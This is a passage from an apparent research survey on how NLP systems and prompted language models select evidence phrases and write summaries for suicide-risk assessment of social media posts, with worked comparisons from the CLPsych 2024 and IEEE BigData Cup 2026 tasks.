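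A highlight of this kind is faithful in a narrow sense, since "I" really was the predictor's only input, but it is useless to a clinician. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the highlights of trained systems contain such codes. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the selected words and had it guess the system's decision. For the design of Lei and colleagues, it guessed correctly for 69% of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and for 41% of news articles, where chance is 25%. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

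Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second failure that is harder to notice. A selector may base its decision on one passage but output another that will lead the predictor to the same answer. In the running example, it could predict "moderate" because of the word "weeks" and then select "Nobody would notice if I were gone". The highlight looks sensible and the predictor did use it, but it leaves out the word that determined the decision. Training the selector on human-marked evidence makes this more likely, because the selector learns to return what people would mark, regardless of what it relied on.

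### Repairs since 2019

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* added a third model, which predicts the label from the words left out. Training penalises the selector unless this model does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. Selecting only "I" would now be penalised, because the third model could predict the label from the remaining 21 words. The paper also tried giving the selector a predicted label as an extra input. This improved accuracy but increased the risk of degeneration, since a selector that already has a predicted label only needs to encode it in the words it selects.

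Jain and colleagues removed the joint training. In their method, FRESH, a first classifier learns from full texts and provides importance scores, for example from its attention weights. A simple rule turns the scores into a selection, such as the run of k words with the highest total. A second classifier then learns from the selected passages alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second makes the final prediction. Training is much easier, and they report better predictions than with joint training. However, FRESH does not remove every trace of a code. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, 54% of decisions on film reviews could be predicted from the positions FRESH chose, which is much closer to chance than with the original design. On medical articles the figure was 39%, compared with 33% for both chance and the original design.

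Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then looks for a passage that supports this label, and the predictor has to reach the same label from the passage alone. Selecting a passage cannot reduce accuracy, because the label comes from the full text. If the labels match, the passage is sufficient for the label, but the predictor may have relied on something else when it labeled the full text.

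Other repairs gave the predictor some indirect access to the full text, for instance by having the selector and the predictor share an encoder. However, *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that degeneration persists when both parts are built from modern pretrained models.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that the selector can create a false pattern even when the data contain none. For example, full stops are unrelated to whether a review is positive, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, they become a sign of a positive review in the text the predictor receives. In one experiment, a selector with no incentive to pick useful text chose about 10% of each text, and a predictor trained on these excerpts reached roughly 95% accuracy on the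 training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new texts, so memorisation could account for part of the 95%.

Their fix trains an attacker, a second selector that looks for words in a negative review that the predictor will label positive, and vice versa. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. In nine comparisons on beer reviews, this raised the F1 for agreement with human-marked words by 0.9 to 9 points. These text experiments all used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

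When the task was to judge the service in hotel reviews, accuracy did not indicate the quality of the evidence. The original design labelled 97.5% of reviews correctly, but its selected words agreed with the human-marked ones at an F1 of only 33.5. With the attacker, F1 rose to 47.1 while accuracy was 97.0%. Dai and Goebel train a small selector and predictor to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger pair. They report better predictions from the small models, but this does not necessarily mean the highlights are better.

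*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) uses one model both to select evidence and to assign labels, so there is no second model to receive a coded message. The model cuts a long text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and scores each excerpt separately for every label. In the main version, the highest score for a label becomes the text's score for that label, and the excerpt that produced it is the evidence. The model learned from stories that had content warnings only for the story as a whole, and it then judged individual passages for seven warnings with 71% average accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B, a general-purpose language model, reached 75%. An excerpt of 256 tokens is far longer than the invented post, so this approach would be better for finding the relevant post in a user's long history than for finding the relevant phrase.

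Some recent systems still separate extraction from prediction but don't always restrict the predictor to the extracted text. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), a model trained on other models' labels extracts sentences from the report. A separate classifier then makes the prediction from either those sentences alone or the sentences and the full report. Only the first option guarantees that the prediction depends solely on the extracted sentences.

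### CLPsych 2024: selection without marked spans

The 2024 CLPsych task supplied the label, so teams only had to select the evidence for it, but they had almost no marked evidence to build a selector from. In *Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization*, Tanaka and Fukazawa (2024) made their own training data using a list of phrases that refer directly to suicide. They treated the 557 sentences containing a listed phrase as positive examples and drew 527 negative examples from the other 31,428 sentences. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to distinguish the two groups.

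The best version had an accuracy of .996 on held-out sentences, which is one error in 223. The phrase list had also supplied the labels for those sentences, so the figure mainly shows that BERT had learned the list. More usefully, the classifier also picked out sentences that expressed a wish to die in words not on the list. It typically erred by highlighting sentences in which people denied suicidal intent or wrote about someone else's, because the phrase list had marked such sentences as positive too.

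Using the classifier's sentences alone, the team had the highest precision in the task, .919, and a recall of .912. These scores measure similarity in meaning to the experts' highlights, not exact overlap. A second version added the most negative sentences, up to a total of 300 words, and used a language model to fill any remaining space. Recall rose to .944, the highest of any team, while precision fell to .906. Tanaka and Fukazawa found that highlights with a higher risk probability tended to have higher precision, but the probability of negative sentiment made no difference. Since 300 words could cover most or all of a short post, the sentiment step probably raised recall more by adding text than by identifying evidence.

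The SWELL team (Varadarajan, Lahnala and colleagues) based the method in *Archetypes and Entropy* on the interpersonal theory of suicide, a psychological theory that names three factors: feeling like a burden, feeling that one doesn't belong, and an acquired capability that includes a reduced fear of death. The team's psychologists wrote typical statements for each factor, with six subtypes for the third. A language model turned each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the average for each factor or subtype became its "archetype". The program compared every sentence in a post with all eight archetypes and highlighted roughly the quarter that were closest.

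The sentence "Nobody would notice if I were gone" should have an embedding close to the archetype for not belonging, even though it never mentions suicide. The keyword approach has no direct way to find such a sentence. "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps" is evidence of belonging, but embeddings often place opposite statements on the same topic near each other, so it could be wrongly highlighted as evidence of not belonging. The reader would at least see which factor each highlight matched.

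The team's other method used pairs of small language models. One model trained on posts by users at no risk and the other on posts by users at some level of risk. Each model gives every token a probability based on the words before it, and the score of a sentence is the largest difference between them:

score = max over tokens of [log p_risk(token) − log p_no risk(token)]

The formula printed in the paper reverses the two terms, which contradicts the paper's own description. Suppose that after "Nobody would notice if I were", the no-risk model gives "gone" a probability of .001 and the risk model gives it .01. The difference in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. Because the score is a maximum, one such token is enough to select the whole sentence.

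The team trained separate models for low, moderate and high risk, but paired each only with the no-risk model. The method therefore finds signs of risk in general, as does the weighted-phrase classifier of Sandu and colleagues. The team could easily have looked for evidence of a particular level by pairing the moderate-risk model with the high-risk one.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Weighted recall |
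|---|---|---|---|
| Random 25% of sentences | .887 | .894 | .790 |
| Post titles only | .862 | .894 | .840 |
| Archetypes | .897 | .914 | .816 |
| Entropy difference | .901 | .884 | .621 |
| Entropy difference × archetypes | .906 | .897 | .648 |
| Tanaka and Fukazawa, risk classifier only | .912 | .919 | – |
| Tanaka and Fukazawa, all steps | .944 | .906 | – |

Sentences drawn at random (first row) come within .06 of the best recall in the competition, which supports the suspicion that many sentences in these posts would count as evidence. Random selection scores well ahead of both entropy methods on weighted recall, which penalises highlighting more text than the experts did. Only the archetypes beat random selection on all three measures, by .010, .020 and .026. Selecting only the titles gave the best weighted recall, so people who post in this forum apparently tend to put the main point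 first. Varadarajan and colleagues reran these comparisons after finding bugs in their official submissions.

### Learning from marked phrases in the IEEE BigData Cup

The 2026 Cup gave teams a training set with the evidence already marked, which the CLPsych teams did not have. In that set, 36% of the posts have one evidence phrase, 28% have two or more, and 36% have none. A system must therefore also learn when to return nothing, which none of the CLPsych methods above was designed to do. A program that always highlights the top quarter of a post would be wrong on all of the 36% that have no evidence phrase.

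The traditional approach is a tagger, which labels every token as inside or outside the evidence. Feng and colleagues trained one from MentalRoBERTa as a baseline. Their main system instead prompts Qwen2.5, a general language model, to copy out, word for word, the shortest spans of the post that justify the risk level, or to answer "NONE". Training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, so that the system is more likely to answer with the annotators' phrases.

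Feng and colleagues trained five adapters, each on a different four fifths of the data, and kept a phrase if at least two adapters produced it. This rule reduced the number of phrases per post from 1.52 to 1.15. They chose the threshold because it brought the number of phrases closer to what single adapters produced on held-out posts, but they didn't test whether the phrases it removed were wrong. The rule also seems to require identical wording apart from capitals. If one adapter copied "Nobody would notice if I were gone" and another only "if I were gone", neither would count as support for the other.

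The table gives phrase F1, the Cup's measure of overlap with the annotators' phrases averaged over posts, for different combinations of training tasks.

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and risk level | Evidence, risk level and factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa tagger | .704 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | .768 | .779 | .782 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | .776 | .787 | .779 |

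Moving from the tagger to a large language model brought the biggest gain. Learning to predict the risk level as well added about .011 for both sizes of Qwen2.5. Feng and colleagues warn against concluding that a model finds better evidence once it has learned what the levels mean. They trained every version for the same number of passes through its data, and joint training put more examples into each pass, so those adapters also received more updates. A fair test would give the evidence-only adapter the same number of updates. Learning the factors, shown in the third column, helped the smaller model slightly and hurt the larger one. All of the scores come from single adapters on posts they had not trained on, so they do not measure how well the two-of-five rule works.

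Systems can also use marked spans without copying them out. *Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting moral themes in text, describes a selector trained on human-marked words, with a penalty for broken-up selections. The selector's output shifts the final classifier's attention towards the selected words, but the classifier can still use the rest of the text. The selector's agreement with the human marks is therefore only weak evidence of which words the classifier used.

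### Forcing the evidence to fit the label

A system that predicts the label and the evidence separately may place a post at the lowest risk level, "indicator", and still highlight a phrase as evidence of suicide risk. The Cup system in *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prevents this contradiction with a fixed rule. Its evidence model considers phrases around words from a suicide-related list and keeps those it rates as probable evidence. If the separate risk model has predicted "indicator", the rule deletes all the kept phrases and returns "none".

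Indicator posts rarely have marked evidence, so the rule should remove some false highlights and raise the score. But it can also delete real evidence when the risk model wrongly predicts "indicator". In cross-validation, the final risk model predicted "indicator" for 550 posts and was wrong about 37 of them. Posts at the higher levels always have marked evidence, so the rule would delete any of it that the evidence model had found in those 37 posts. An earlier version of the risk model made 42 such errors, and Hu and colleagues cite the reduction as a reason for preferring the final one.

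They report a test F1 of .7605 for the evidence but give no score without the rule, so its net effect is unknown. The test favours the rule because they removed the 23 indicator posts that had marked evidence before splitting the data. The rule must fail on these posts even when the risk model is right. They also corrected some annotations and allowed posts by the same user to appear in both training and test data, so their score is not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues.

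Even if the rule does raise the score, it makes the evidence tidier but no more informative, because it empties the output after every "indicator" prediction, whatever the post contains. It also removes useful contradictions. Suppose the risk model rates the invented post as "indicator" but the evidence model selects "Nobody would notice if I were gone". One of the two may be wrong, and a clinician who saw both outputs would have a reason to reread the post. With the rule in place, the clinician sees the lowest risk level and no evidence against it. Hu and colleagues could have kept the phrase and marked the post for review, which would lower F1 somewhat on this data but preserve the warning when the risk model's rating is too low.

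## Prompting language models to quote evidence

A general-purpose language model can look for evidence without any training on marked passages. The user gives the model a post and asks it to quote the relevant parts, and the model generates the quotes. Several teams in the 2024 CLPsych task used this method. Their models had at most 70 billion parameters, and newer models have long surpassed them. The teams' main technical problem was that the models did not reliably copy text exactly, and models from 2026 still have this problem.

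### From prompt to highlight

Uluslu, Michail and Clematide (2024), in *Utilizing Large Language Models to Identify Evidence of Suicidality Risk*, ran Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on a laptop. In the first prompt, they told the model to act as an expert in suicide prevention, gave it a post and the risk level of the person who wrote it, and asked for all relevant snippets from the post, separated by semicolons. In the second, they supplied the post again with the model's first answer and told the model to return only the snippets. An ordinary program then searched for each snippet in the post, replacing up to four characters where needed to restore the original wording, and discarded any snippet it still couldn't find.

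Suppose the writer of the invented post had misspelled "notice" and typed "Nobody would notise if I were gone". The table shows how the system would handle some possible outputs.

| Model output (invented) | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "not slept properly for weeks" | Exact copy | Kept |
| "Nobody would notice if I were gone" | Corrected spelling | Kept, with "notise" restored |
| "Every Sunday my sister calls" | Changed word order | Discarded |
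| "I feel completely alone" | Invented text | Discarded |
| "These lines suggest isolation" | Commentary | Removed by the second prompt |

The first prompt says that the author has "at least" the given level of risk. This wording asks for evidence that the risk is moderate or higher, but not for evidence that it is no higher than moderate, so it does little to make the model quote the sentence about the sister.

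The second prompt can also introduce errors, because the model regenerates the whole list and may alter a snippet it had copied correctly. The four-character allowance is strict for a whole sentence but very loose for a single word. Applied literally, it would let "gone" match any other four-letter word in the post. If the model rewords the most important sentence, the program deletes it, and the clinician never learns that the model had selected it. Uluslu and colleagues do not report how many snippets were deleted for this reason. Their system ranked eighth among 15 teams, with a recall of .910.

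### Why models change what they copy

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, using probabilities based on the prompt and the answer so far. The post affects these probabilities, but nothing ties a position in the answer to a position in the post. Correct spellings are far more common than misspellings in training text, so the model may write "notice" even when the post contains "notise".

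A team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that Llama 2 70B altered text it was asked to quote. In *Exploring Instructive Prompts for Large Language Models in the Extraction of Evidence* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the model changed "beleive" to "believe" and sometimes left out small words such as "just". Random sampling did not cause these changes, because the team had set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. The changes were intermittent, so it is hard to write a program that reverses them.

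Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) report in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models also change capital letters and correct factual mistakes. Correcting facts could do harm here, since a clinician may need to see a person's false beliefs about themselves or others.

How often copying fails depends on the model and the text. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, told models to copy passages from Czech and Slovak documents that supported a claim. Mixtral 8x7B returned invalid output for 61.8% of the 186 samples. Larger models were generally more reliable, but the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss performed unexpectedly poorly. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, failed about as often as DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion.

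*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) tested more recent open models on six datasets. When the models listed passages, each with a little surrounding text to locate it, a program could not find 8.5% of the passages in the source, including 22.4% of those from legal texts. When the models reproduced the whole text with tags around the passages, the text differed from the original in 34.6% of outputs. Forcing exact copying raised Gemma 4 31B's F1 from 36.3 to 50.7 on essays by learners of English. Those essays contain many errors, as forum posts often do, so copying is probably harder than average in posts too.

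### Keeping quotations exact

Chen and colleagues used stricter string matching than Uluslu and colleagues. They discarded every extraction that did not match the post exactly, ignoring capitalization, and told the model to keep its phrases short. A short phrase gives the model fewer chances to alter the wording, but it also contains less context.

Another remedy is to run the model several times and keep every quote that matches the post exactly. Sandu and colleagues, for example, ran their language model eight times on each post. In *Team ISM at CLPsych 2024* (Tran and Matsui, 2024), the repeated prompts contained different pieces of knowledge about the task, which the model had generated. If a model copies a given sentence correctly in half of all runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one correct copy in eight is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. If it copies the sentence correctly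 in only one run in 20, the chance is about 34%. At a temperature of zero, eight runs of the same prompt would normally repeat the same mistake. Each run can also add irrelevant passages, which exact matching does not remove.

Blanco-Cuaresma (2024), in *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, used a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed, to prevent the model from altering quotations as it generated them. Each post's grammar allows only a list of quotations made up of the post's words in their original order. At every step, the program excludes all tokens that would break the rules, and the model chooses from the rest. If the post contains "notise" and not "notice", the model cannot produce "notice".

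The grammar does not stop the model from quoting the same passage twice or listing passages out of order, although Blanco-Cuaresma did not see this happen. A grammar that required the right order but let the model skip words would accept a misquotation such as "I have slept properly for weeks". Semin and colleagues prevent such skips with LogitMatch, which lets the model begin a quotation at any token in the text. The model can then only continue with the next token or close the quotation. If the same words occur twice, LogitMatch does not identify which occurrence the model selected.

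A grammar that constrains only the output format does not ensure that a model quotes the text exactly. Chen and colleagues used one to suppress commentary, but Llama still corrected spellings. In Štulc and Drchal's tests, when a tool enforced only the format and the set of labels, 9.2% of the listed passages could not be found in the source text.

A model can also identify evidence without copying it. Kim (2025), in *A Baseline for Self-state Identification and Classification in Mental Health Data*, split the posts of the 2025 CLPsych task into sentences and had Gemma 2 9B judge them one at a time. The program already has each sentence, so the model only needs to return a decision. This worked better than letting the model highlight passages of any length, and it came third of 14 systems with a recall of .579. Kim credits the simpler decision and the fact that the human annotators' highlights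 were often about a sentence long.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Every highlight occurs in the post | Reworded evidence disappears, and loose matching can pick the wrong words |
| Repeated runs with exact matching | Every highlight occurs in the post | The same error may recur in every run, and irrelevant passages accumulate |
| Constraint on the post's own words | The model cannot alter or invent words | The model may repeat itself or choose badly |
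| Judging whole sentences | Every highlight is a complete sentence from the post | The highlight is too long when only part of a sentence matters |

Such constraints require control over how the model generates each token, so they do not work with a chat service that returns only finished text. The CLPsych teams could use them because they had to run their models locally anyway.

None of the remedies ensures that a quotation is good evidence. "Slept properly for weeks" is a continuous, exact quotation from the invented post, but it reverses the writer's meaning. Judging whole sentences would prevent this error, but the next sentence in a post can also change a quotation's meaning. If the invented post had continued "At least that is what I used to think", "Nobody would notice if I were gone" would be misleading on its own. Štulc and Drchal warn that users may mistake a guarantee of exact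 copying for a guarantee of correctness.

Requiring exact copying can make a model's bad choices of highlights more visible in its scores. On a dataset of toxic comments, the smallest model Štulc and Drchal tested had an F1 of 28.7 without this constraint and 13.2 with it. The scoring method probably explains much of the drop. An output with a copying error was scored as having no highlights, which was the right answer for the 48.6% of comments in which the annotators had not agreed on any toxic passage. With exact copying, all of the model's unnecessary highlights counted against it.

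### Listing passages or marking up the text

Most of the 2024 prompts had the model list its quotations. A model can instead reproduce the whole post with tags around the evidence, which shows where each passage is even if the same words occur several times. Semin and colleagues found tagging the most consistent approach across four tasks. Asking for the numerical position of each passage worked badly, because models are poor at counting characters.

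Štulc and Drchal constrained tagging with a program that tracks how far the model has copied and allows only the next piece of the text or a valid tag. This failed in 56 of 255,312 outputs, always because a model used up its token limit or never finished its preliminary reasoning. Of the three methods they compared, constrained tagging missed the least human-marked text on every dataset. But listing passages gave a higher average F1 on four of the six datasets, because tagging produced too many highlights and made them too long. In the legal texts, its highlights averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the human ones.

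Štulc and Drchal explain that a model copying out the whole text must decide at every possible passage whether to open a tag, and tends to open too many. Extra highlights may be acceptable if a clinician will check each one, since deleting a bad highlight is easier than finding a missing one, but they are less acceptable if the highlights are meant to save the clinician from reading the post. Tagging also took 3.6 times as many tokens as listing in the legal texts when the models did not reason first, though the difference would hardly matter for a 22-word post.

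Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, tested 15 models and 20 prompts on 100 examples in which a text supported or contradicted a statement. As in the 2024 CLPsych task, the prompt gave the label, so the model only had to find the passages that justified it. The best prompt for supported statements had the model write a short explanation, list the passages and then reproduce the text with the passages marked. At best, 30% of the model's selections matched the human ones exactly. The average overlap, measured as the text in both selections divided by the text in either, reached about 70%. The models usually found the right place but seldom began and ended the selection at the same words as a person.

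### What to include in the prompt

Chen and colleagues compared three prompts on the same model. In the simplest, they told the model that the post contains suicidal ideation and asked for phrases that are evidence of the risk. The second prompt lists six kinds of evidence, including sadness or fear, thoughts of self-harm, difficulty in handling stress and a lack of support. The third has a different list for each risk level. The high-risk list includes plans and calls for help, and the low-risk list includes overly dramatic reactions.

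Singh, Mao and colleagues at the University of Southampton gave their models the six aspects from the annotators' guidelines (*Extraction and Summarization of Suicidal Ideation Evidence in Social Media Content*). They then added three worked examples, chosen from groups of posts that differed in meaning, emotion and sentiment. In a further version, the examples showed step-by-step reasoning through the aspects before the final list of evidence.

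The table compares these prompts with the two systems described above, using the task's own measures for highlights.

| Prompt | Model | Recall | Precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 2 70B | .904 | .918 | .740 |
| List of factors (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 2 70B | .912 | .915 | .679 |
| Factors by risk level (Chen and colleagues) | Llama 2 70B | .919 | .917 | .701 |
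| Six aspects (Singh and colleagues) | Mixtral 8x7B | .914 | .911 | .675 |
| Six aspects and examples (Singh and colleagues) | Mixtral 8x7B | .914 | .907 | .651 |
| Six aspects, examples and reasoning (Singh and colleagues) | Tulu 2 70B | .943 | .916 | .527 |
| One example and a grammar (Blanco-Cuaresma) | OpenHermes 2.5 7B | .907 | .912 | .738 |
| Two-step prompt (Uluslu and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | .910 | .916 | .742 |

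The list of factors raised recall by .008 but lowered weighted recall by .061, so the model covered slightly more of the evidence by highlighting considerably more text. Every prompt in the table has higher recall than a random quarter of the sentences, but none reaches the random selection's weighted recall of .790. Two of the five other models that Blanco-Cuaresma tried with the same prompt scored slightly above .790. These prompts therefore found relevant passages, but most highlighted more text than necessary.

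Step-by-step reasoning appears to have helped most, and Singh and colleagues credit it with the high recall of their last version. But they switched from Mixtral to the larger Tulu at the same time, and did not test Tulu without reasoning or Mixtral with it. The larger model or the longer highlights could therefore account for the gain. Only their comparison of Mixtral with and without examples isolates a single change, and the examples did not improve recall.

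The choice of factors can affect whether a model quotes a particular passage, even when it barely changes the averages. Chen and colleagues' list mentions only a lack of support, so nothing in it would lead a model to quote "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps". The Southampton prompt mentions social support and stable relationships in general, which covers that sentence. Chen and colleagues noticed that the order of the factors can also change the output. Their model returned whole sentences for some posts and single keywords for others.

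Blanco-Cuaresma presented the worked example as an earlier exchange in which the model had answered correctly. In informal tests, this worked slightly better than describing the example in the instructions. Popovič and Färber's chosen prompt uses the same arrangement. Blanco-Cuaresma's example came from a high-risk user, and almost all the models did better on high-risk users than on others. Adding examples from the other risk levels might therefore help.

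### How newer models compare with people

Agreement between people limits how well any prompt can score. In Jarolím and colleagues' fact-checking data, two people's highlights for the same claim agreed at an F1 of only 48. DeepSeek-R1 32B and Qwen3 14B reached 55 and 56 against one of the two sets of human highlights. The models' scores exclude samples where their output was invalid, and those may well have been the harder ones, so the scores do not show that the models are better than people. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) covers translation errors, propaganda and errors in generated text. It reports only moderate agreement between models and people, but similar error rates for models and skilled crowd workers.

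In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and, if the label was correct, to quote the evidence for it. These quotes are called extractive self-explanations. One task was to find signs of forced labour in news articles, which resembles risk assessment because experts had defined the indicators in advance.

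The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of tokens on which the model and the people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Evidence for | Kappa across the four models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | mostly .4 to .6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | .12 to .17 |
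| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | .19 to .27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | .21 to .48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | .27 to .41 |
| Claims about climate change | .12 to .24 |

The models came closer to the human selections where the evidence contained obvious keywords, such as "hours" for overtime. Abuse of vulnerability has no such keywords, and agreement on it was barely above chance. Models would probably match human selections more closely on a post that mentions suicide outright than on one that says "Nobody would notice if I were gone." The low figures for climate claims are partly due to the difficulty of the task, since pairs of human annotators reached only .36.

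Even a plausible self-explanation may not be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made that prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. However, when Brandl and Eberle masked words in the texts, the words the models had quoted affected the predictions at least as much as the words humans had selected, so self-explanations can contain information about what a model relied on.

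The passages a model treats as evidence may depend on the prompt. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own label for it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits focused more on the passages that people had marked as evidence. A prompt that guided the models with rationales brought the edits even closer to those passages, but made them less likely to change the label.

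## Writing a summary of the evidence

However a system finds its highlights, they consist of words the person wrote, and each one belongs to a single post. A summary in the 2024 CLPsych task had to cover the user. Suppose the writer of the invented post adds another, equally invented, two weeks later:

> My sister is moving abroad next month and I don't know how often we will talk.

A system could highlight this sentence and, in the first post, "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps". A clinician most needs to know that the only support the writer mentioned may be about to weaken. Neither highlight contains that point, but a summary can state it in one sentence. The task seldom tested this ability to combine posts, though, because most users in Chim and colleagues' data had only one annotated post.

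For the first post alone, a system might highlight "not slept properly for weeks", "Nobody would notice if I were gone" and "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps". The summary might again read: "The writer describes weeks of poor sleep and a belief that nobody would miss them. They mention no plan, and weekly calls from a sister give some support." The summary takes more work to check than the highlights, which a reader can find in the post immediately.

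| Claim in the summary | Where a reader can check it |
|---|---|
| Weeks of poor sleep | First sentence |
| A belief that nobody would miss them | Second sentence, with a small step from "notice" to "miss" |
| No mention of a plan | No single sentence, so the reader has to go through the whole post |
| Weekly calls from a sister | Third sentence |
| Some support from the calls | Third sentence ("that helps"), though "some" is the summarizer's judgement |

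The label is "moderate" rather than "high" partly because the writer mentions no plan. This is easy to check in a post of three sentences, but for someone with a long history of posts, it means reading all of them, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A summary that says "They have no plan" instead of "They mention no plan" makes a claim about the person that the post can't support.

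Language models sometimes add claims that have no basis in the text. Sandu and colleagues noticed that theirs occasionally used gendered pronouns for people who had not mentioned their gender. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (Jeon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that MentaLLaMA, a model trained on mental health posts, tended to produce words such as "stuck" and "bother" regardless of what the user had written. A program can discard an invented highlight because it doesn't match the post, but this check doesn't work for a summary, which is supposed to use new words.

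Summaries also seem to be harder to write for people at lower risk. Across all the submissions, Chim and colleagues found that agreement with the expert summaries fell as the risk level fell. They suggest that the signs are subtler, and that protective factors and the absence of risk factors may be harder to describe. The pattern is based on only 13 low-risk users, but it is worrying because readers have to rely on the summary for both of these, which a list of alarming phrases can't convey.

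### Selecting what goes into the summary

Sandu and colleagues made their least compute-intensive summaries without a language model. They took the sentences that their weighted-phrase classifier had selected and shortened the list with TextRank. TextRank turns a text into a network in which sentences that share more words have stronger links. It then scores each sentence based on the scores of the sentences linked to it, and returns the top-scoring ones as the summary.

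Every sentence in a TextRank summary can be traced to the original post, but the method favours whatever a person repeats. In a long post about a breakup, a single sentence about a plan would probably score low because it shares few words with the rest. TextRank also can't add a statement that the post mentions no plan.

In the extract-then-generate design, a language model writes the summary from passages extracted in an earlier step. Sandu and colleagues gave OpenHermes the same classifier-selected sentences and told it to act as a psychologist and therapist, summarize any indications of suicidal thoughts, and support them with evidence from the text. For comparison, they also ran the prompt on the whole posts. The prompt had to end with "Analysis" because otherwise the model tended to invent or copy content.

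Uluslu and colleagues selected whole posts. They based their system on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program retrieves relevant texts and a language model writes its answer with those texts in the prompt. Their users had written well over 100 posts each on average, across all of Reddit, and they ran their model with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Three small models, trained to rate sadness, fear and anger, scored every post. The prompt then contained the five posts rated highest for sadness, their emotion scores as percentages, and the user's risk level. This system came first in the summary task.

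Both teams also had variants scored. Consistency in the table is the average probability that a summary sentence does not contradict a sentence in the expert's summary. The contradiction score is based on the worst conflict for each sentence, so lower is better.

| Team | What the summarizer received | Consistency | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uluslu and colleagues | Five saddest posts with emotion scores | .979 | .064 |
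| Uluslu and colleagues | Five saddest posts, no emotion scores | .976 | .074 |
| Uluslu and colleagues | Five longest posts, no emotion scores | .947 | .120 |
| Sandu and colleagues | Selected sentences, language model | .973 | .081 |
| Sandu and colleagues | Whole posts, language model | .964 | .104 |
| Sandu and colleagues | Selected sentences, TextRank | .901 | .238 |

The choice of posts mattered much more than the emotion scores in the prompt, which made almost no difference. The second and third rows differ only in how the team chose the posts, and the average probability of contradiction (one minus consistency) rises from .024 to .053.

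This doesn't establish that sadness is a particularly good criterion, because length is a weak baseline. Someone's five longest Reddit posts may be about a game or a broken laptop, and they could also have exceeded the model's token limit. The experts based their summaries only on posts in r/SuicideWatch, and no user in the test set had more than three of those. Giving the model only those posts would have been a more demanding comparison, but the team doesn't report one. Choosing by sadness also has a drawback that may not show up in the scores. If the writer of the invented post had described a happy weekend with the sister in another post, that post would almost certainly not be among the five saddest, so the summary could not include it alongside the evidence of risk.

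The gap between TextRank and the language model is large, although both worked from the same sentences. Some of it may be due to style, since TextRank returns first-person sentences from the posts while the experts wrote about the user in the third person. Using a language model also does not guarantee a better score. Koushik and colleagues gave Llama 2 the posts together with highlights chosen by attention weights, and their system also had a consistency of .901.

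Sandu and colleagues conclude that focused input produces better summaries than whole posts. The difference of .009 is small, but two further versions with shorter extracts scored .971 and .974, so all three versions with extracts scored higher than the one with whole posts. The model's output was partly random, and it is unknown how much a second run of any version would have differed. Shorter input also gives a model less material to make claims about, so a summary can become more consistent by leaving things out. Neither comparison measures what the summaries omitted.

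The risk level in the prompt may affect a summary's content as much as the choice of posts does. Uluslu and colleagues told their model that the level was "confirmed" and asked for a hypothesis of that level of suicidality. They inspected the output and found that the model often missed clinical cues, such as an intent to self-harm, for users labelled low or moderate. If an expert rated someone too low, the summary could therefore leave out the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

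### Grading and revising drafts

Jeon and colleagues combined extraction with a step that chooses among several drafts. They called their system dual-prompting because it uses one prompt for highlights and another for the summary.

1. MentaLLaMA, in the role of a psychiatrist, extracts phrases from each post. The prompt includes the risk level, worked examples and any words in the post that appear in a dictionary of suicide-related terms.
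2. A language model receives the posts, the extracted phrases and the risk level, and explains why the user is at that level. The prompt sets a limit of 300 letters, about twice the length of the example summary above.
3. The system generates several candidate summaries in this way.
4. SOLAR, a general-purpose language model, grades each candidate's consistency with the posts from 1 to 10, and the system keeps the one with the highest grade.

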